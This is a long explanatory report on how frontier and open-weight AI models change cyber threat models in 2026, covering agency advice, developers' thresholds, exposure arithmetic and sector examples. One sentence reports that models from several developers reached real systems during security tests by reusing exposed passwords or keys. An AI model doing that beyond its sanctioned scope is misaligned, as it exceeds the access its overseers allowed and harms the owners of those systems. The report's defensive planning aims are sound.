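Restricting a model also becomes less useful over time. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, attackers can use it instead, so keeping the restricted model from honest users protects very little. Anthropic's rule about vulnerabilities that other models can already find implies this. It would make sense to relax the limits on older models as open ones catch up. There is some reason to do this gradually, because AISI hasn't tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits as well as Mythos 5 does, and many criminals can't run such a large model on their own machines.

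## What to assume in threat models and security plans

Most organisations can't influence who gets a restricted model or when a developer publishes new weights, but they can decide which attackers to prepare for. Security teams record that decision in a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what means and against what. Without one, a company can easily spend its budget defending against unlikely attacks while overlooking an old server exposed to the internet.

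### The entries in a threat model

AI developers build threat models too, and a hospital could use the method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) just as well. The team starts from the worst outcomes, such as a blackout or a huge data leak, and lists the steps an attacker would need to take to cause them. It states the skills, tools and money it assumes the attacker has. Then it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today, because AI does the most harm where it removes one.

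*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. It proposes specifying six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. AI can make up for a lack of technical skill or knowledge, and one person running many agents needs less of an organisation, but AI is much less help with tasks such as laundering a ransom.

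| Entry | How AI changes it |
|---|---|
| Aims | Hardly at all. Attackers still want money, secrets or disruption |
| Skill | "They wouldn't know how" is no longer a safe reason to cross out a threat |
| Money | One attacker tried more than 1,200 websites for about $5,000 in tokens |
| Time | Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours |
| Targets | Small and obscure organisations too, since checking one more costs almost nothing |
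| Ways in | Mostly old weaknesses so far, but zero-days are within reach of more attackers |

The first row is based on the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The agency considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals, but highly likely to let those groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

A threat model should have a separate, dated entry for the attacker's AI model and harness. For example, the assumption that open-weight models can't finish a browser exploit was reasonable in July 2026, when Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks on ExploitBench. By October it was wrong, because GLM-5.3 had broken six versions of Firefox.

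### Few strong attackers or many weak ones

In May 2025, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. It was almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. This suggests planning for both a few capable attackers who have frontier models and want something from a particular victim, and a much larger number who have common tools and will rob the easiest targets.

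A hypothetical example illustrates why frontier AI models and widely available AI tools call for different defences. Suppose attackers using widely available tools try to break into a company's systems 1,000 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one break-in that year is 63%. If better logins and faster updates stop 90% of the attempts, the chance falls to about 10%.

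Now suppose a determined attacker has five possible routes into the company, each with an independent 50% chance of working. An opportunist who fails on one route moves on to another company, but this attacker tries all five and has a 97% chance of getting in. Closing four of the routes is hard work and still leaves a 50% chance. The company therefore also has to limit what such an attacker can do once inside.

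The first calculation is too simple, because attackers who use the same harness tend to look for the same vulnerabilities. A company either has a vulnerability that nearly all of these attackers will find, or is fairly safe from them. This makes it even more worthwhile to find and fix the obvious vulnerabilities.

| Defence | A few attackers with frontier models | Many attackers with common tools |
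|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Stops attacks through published flaws, but not zero-days | Among the most valuable, since most attacks use known weaknesses |
| Phishing-resistant login | Closes one important route | Among the most valuable, since stolen passwords are cheap and easy to try |
| Less exposed software | Among the most valuable, because it works against unknown flaws | Among the most valuable, because automated searches find less |
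| Network separation | Among the most valuable, because it limits a break-in nobody could prevent | Useful, mainly for containing ransomware |
| Detection | Among the most valuable, if somebody responds in time | Useful, though the response has to be fast |
| Backups | Help after sabotage, not after spying | Among the most valuable against ransomware, but no help if criminals threaten to publish data |

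A phishing-resistant login usually uses a passkey, a secret key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site. An employee can type a password or a texted code into a fake page, but not a passkey. Passkeys don't stop attackers who, like ShinyHunters affiliates, steal the token a website issues after a successful login.

Taking software off the public internet works well under both assumptions and doesn't require a forecast about AI. A server that outsiders can't reach is safe from most of them, whatever model they use. This is often cheap too, though people who still use the server may object.

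The evidence for relying on detection against strong models is weaker and comes mainly from Irregular's evasion scores. An alert is also useful only if someone can act on it in time. If an intrusion takes three hours, a company that reads its alerts every morning will usually learn of the theft after it has happened.

### Official advice from April to December 2026

CSA Singapore's advisory of 15 April began with mostly ordinary measures. It told organisations to fix every high-severity or critical flaw on internet-facing systems and to require multi-factor authentication for administrators. Old systems that don't support this should accept connections only from approved addresses. The advisory also told organisations to secure or disconnect test systems and delete dormant accounts.

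Its longer-term measures included a complete inventory of systems and a way to respond to stolen credentials within minutes instead of hours. Without an inventory, a company may leave forgotten servers unpatched.

The British government wrote to business leaders the same month, recommending Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme covering protection against the most common attacks, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. In a companion post reported by The Record, NCSC head Richard Horne wrote that AI would increasingly expose organisations that hadn't taken appropriate steps.

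On 22 June, the heads of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months, and asked leaders to do five things:

- connect fewer systems to the outside and isolate those that don't need a connection
- install fixes faster
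- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- tighten control over who can log in to what
- rehearse the response to a break-in

The agencies admitted that none of this was new, only more urgent.

Patching faster is hard because the number of patches is also growing. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to expect a wave of fixes for decades of neglected problems. In November, Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, Martin reported.

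New Zealand's NCSC suggests ranking flaws in open-source components by how severe the effect would be, how accessible the system is and how easy the flaw is to exploit. AI has made it difficult to judge how easy a flaw is to exploit, as Mythos Preview's results showed when compared with Microsoft's ratings. Accessibility is a safer guide, since a company can check for itself which of its systems outsiders can reach.

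The NCSC gave the most demanding advice in a post on 1 December, after OpenAI's models had solved the Zero Energy range. The agency thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. That would include its own assessment of May 2025, which it has since followed with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a set of projections to 2028. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the post in detail.

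The NCSC wants organisations to take systems off the internet wherever possible and patch the rest within hours. If they can't scan, patch or monitor an old system that faces the internet, they should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume that somebody may already have broken in. The NCSC also asks them to use passkeys where possible, keep tested backups and practise responding to incidents.

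The NCSC's most important forecast for planning, in the same post, is that open-weight models will reach the cyber ability of today's best closed models during 2027. The NCSC also says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could already break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet basic standards. It doesn't claim that AI can reliably break into well-defended organisations.

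The forecast is based on the lag that AISI measured, so it assumes that open-weight developers keep up their pace and keep publishing weights. Moonshot or Z.ai could stop publishing, or governments could stop them. Planning for early 2027 is still safer than planning for late 2027, because preparing too late could allow a break-in, while preparing too early mostly means finishing some useful work sooner than necessary.

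The "within hours" part of the advice is the most likely to cause trouble, because a company that installed every new version of its tools immediately could have installed the malicious versions of Nx before anyone removed them. CSA Singapore's advisory accounts for this risk by recommending controlled updates for outside components and testing patches in isolation first. It seems sensible to install security fixes for exposed systems within hours, but to wait a few days before installing routine new versions of code packages.

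### Expert judgement on who gains more

Zhang cites early expert polling by Potter and colleagues (2025) as a sign of growing agreement that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The experts answered before anyone had seen Mythos. Their answers are a reason not to assume that defence will win by default, but a company can't use them to decide how much to spend.

Guo and colleagues reached the same view in 2025 after reviewing research and real cases. They found that AI had helped attackers more than defenders. Defenders were using it to spot threats, but hardly at all to sort and fix vulnerabilities. The researchers thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage, and recommended giving them early access to new models, as Anthropic did a year later.

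*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the NCSC's David Chismon was arguing that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent disconnects the wrong server, while an attacker whose agent crashes a server loses only an afternoon's work.

Defenders can start by using AI for jobs where a mistake does less harm. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. For the first two, a person can check a suggested setting before applying it or compare an alert summary with the original log. Automating the response gains the most speed but carries the risk Chismon describes, so a company might at first let an agent lock a suspicious account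 but not shut down a production line.

### What developers' thresholds count

AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, levels of danger at which a developer promises more testing or stronger safeguards. These might seem to offer planners a shortcut, since a hospital could perhaps ignore a model that stayed below its developer's threshold.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compared its members' thresholds for cyberattacks. The thresholds usually involve the ability either to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or to carry out a complete attack without human help. Many also mention zero-days or well-protected targets.

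Developers' thresholds differ in their details. Amazon's is met if a model would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation beyond what public research and tools already allow. One of Meta's is an automated break-in to a company network that follows best practice. Several frameworks use words such as "significant" or "material" for the help a model gives, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that developers have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

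The thresholds mostly don't count the cumulative effect of common tools. The Forum says it is an open question how to treat help that adds up across many novices, compared with help that lets one attacker do something enormous. If a model helped 10,000 fraudsters each steal an extra $50,000 a year, losses would rise by $500 million a year, though no single theft would look remarkable in a test of the model.

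Meta comes closest to counting this, with a threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, but that threshold covers only Meta's models. No framework adds up what several companies' models do together, or what they do inside a free harness such as Artex. Amazon compares its models with existing public tools, and that baseline changes as the tools do, so the comparison can miss a gradual increase.

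The frameworks also generally have no thresholds for what highly skilled, well-funded attackers could do with a model. The Forum suggests these attackers may get less immediate benefit from AI, though it concedes that they could do great harm. So the thresholds focus on novices who become dangerous with AI's help, and leave out much of what both planning assumptions cover. The thresholds are reasonable for deciding how to release a model, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a model below them is harmless.

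### A race between fixes and open-weight models

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly they get flaws fixed:

exposure = months to produce a fix + months to install it everywhere − lag

Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day a new frontier model appears. The fix takes 3 months to produce and another 5 to install everywhere, and open-weight models catch up with the frontier model in 4 to 7 months. The last users to install the fix are then exposed for between 1 month (3 + 5 − 7) and 4 months (3 + 5 − 4). If this calculation gives a negative number, the exposure is zero.

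The number of people exposed changes even more than the time. If users install the fix steadily from month 3 to month 8, 80% still lack it at month 4, but only 20% do at month 7.

The formula covers attackers who wait for an open-weight model and then find the flaw themselves. A state might instead have a frontier model from the start, which makes the lag zero. Anyone with a good enough public model can also use it to study the fix once it appears, as happened with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. The table shows the longest exposure to each kind of attacker, in months.

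| Plan | Attacker has a frontier model from the start | Attacker waits for an open-weight model | Attacker studies the published fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months to fix, 5 to install | 8 | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| Fix in 1 month instead of 3 | 6 | 0 to 2 | 5 |
| Install in 3 months instead of 5 | 6 | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| Both improvements | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Open-weight models arrive 2 months later | 8 | 0 to 2 | 5 |

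Faster installation of updates is the only single change that helps against all three kinds of attacker, which is a fairly strong argument for spending on automatic updates. They also work when forecasts about the lag turn out wrong. Delaying open-weight models by two months helps as much as either improvement against attackers who wait for such a model, but it doesn't help against the others.

The last column assumes that a public model can turn the fix into an exploit. GLM-5.3 did this for Firefox but failed on Chrome, so the column overstates the danger for the hardest targets. The whole table also assumes that defenders find the flaw on the first day, which is optimistic. Each month they delay the search adds a month to the exposure in the first two columns. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects show how long a known flaw can go unfixed.

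A company can also reduce its exposure without a fix by disconnecting the vulnerable system on the day it learns of the flaw, or by blocking the affected feature. It then doesn't have to patch the flaw before attackers exploit it.

### A small firm

An accountancy firm with 20 staff has little reason to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service. It should assume that large numbers of attackers with common tools will try to break in, because they try every organisation they can find. Its first defences are cheap: passkeys for email and accounting software, automatic updates, a backup that ransomware on the office network can't reach, and a block on logging in to office computers directly from the internet. A British firm could use Cyber Essentials as its checklist.

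A firm that doesn't write its own software has no use for a restricted model that finds zero-days. It relies on its suppliers to find and fix flaws, and on its own computers to install the fixes. If those computers update within a week, the firm's exposure depends largely on its suppliers.

A stronger attacker is most likely to reach the firm through a supplier. The firm can't prevent a breach at a supplier, but it can delete client records it no longer needs and keep a copy of the rest somewhere else.

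### A browser maker

A browser maker has to plan for the strongest attackers, because one exploit could work against hundreds of millions of people. It should search its own code for flaws with the best model it can get, and repeat the search whenever a better one becomes available, because later searches of Firefox found flaws that Mythos Preview had missed.

The head start from restricted access helps a lot here. If the company can produce a fix in two weeks and update nearly all users in another four, it needs about six weeks, well within a four-month lag.

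A software project also has to assume that somebody will use a public model to try to build an attack from every fix it publishes. Firefox took a median of 19 days to ship an update after publishing a fix's code, while GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took about half a day. Publishing the code and the update on the same day would remove that delay, but an open-source project would then have to develop fixes in private, with fewer people to check them. Users who seldom restart their browsers would still be exposed until they did.

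Phishing-resistant login also matters, because an attacker who takes over one developer's account might be able to put malware into the browser's own updates without needing a zero-day.

### A power company

A power company has to plan both for criminals, who may lock its office computers without caring what the company does, and for a hostile state, which may want to turn off the electricity. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned in November that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Horne attributes the risk to decades of collective underspending on technology (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

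The company can't rely on patching quickly, because some machines can be updated only when engineers shut down part of the plant. If a fix takes 3 months to produce and 18 to install, the plant is exposed for 14 months if widely available tools lag frontier models by 7 months, and for 17 months if they lag by 4. Neither three extra months of restricted access to frontier models nor a slightly faster patch would help much.

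The company should therefore separate its networks first, so that engineers can run the plant with the office network switched off and an intruder in the office network can't reach the controls. It also needs monitoring at night, a list of the components inside its software (which may include several old copies of curl), and staff who have practised running equipment by hand and rebuilding systems from backups.

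An attacker needs more than a frontier model to cause a blackout. A 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, insiders and operations that affect physical equipment. A power company should therefore protect its engineering drawings and check carefully who has access to its control rooms.

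### Restricted models first or basic security first

The argument for planning for restricted models first is that they show what everyone will soon face. RUSI's commentary treats Mythos as one example of a class of capability that is likely to spread. On this view, if a company prepares only for today's common attacks, its defenses will always lag behind the models attackers can use.

Those who put basic security first point to how attackers get in. Horne said in November that he expected more incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. In June, Lawfare described a lone hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both sold to the public. Sceptics described by Epoch AI noted that the launch of GPT-5.5, which they considered equal to Mythos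 Preview, brought no catastrophe.

Some of the best evidence that basic security matters comes from frontier models. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A strong model doesn't need a zero-day to break into a company whose password is exposed, so a plan to defend against frontier models also has to begin with basic security.

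The two camps would give the accountancy firm practically the same advice. They would disagree more about a browser maker, which took the basic precautions long ago and is now mostly at risk from unknown flaws. The browser maker should plan for restricted models first.

For companies in between, the disagreement affects particular decisions. The NCSC suggests moving many internet systems behind a corporate VPN, a single protected entrance to the company's network. This works very well against attackers with common tools, because they then face one well-maintained entry point instead of many neglected ones. Against an attacker with a zero-day for the VPN, it helps only if there are further protections behind it. A company that plans only for the basics might stop at the VPN, but one that takes frontier models seriously would also separate the systems behind it and watch for intruders who have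 already got through.

Defenses also differ in how long they take, which probably matters more than their order of importance. Passkeys for administrators might take a few weeks, and disconnecting a forgotten server takes an afternoon. Separating a power company's control systems from its offices can take a year or more. If the NCSC is right about 2027, a company that finishes all the basics before starting the separation will finish too late. It should start the slow work now, alongside the quick jobs, even though the attacks that the slow work is meant to stop are still rare.
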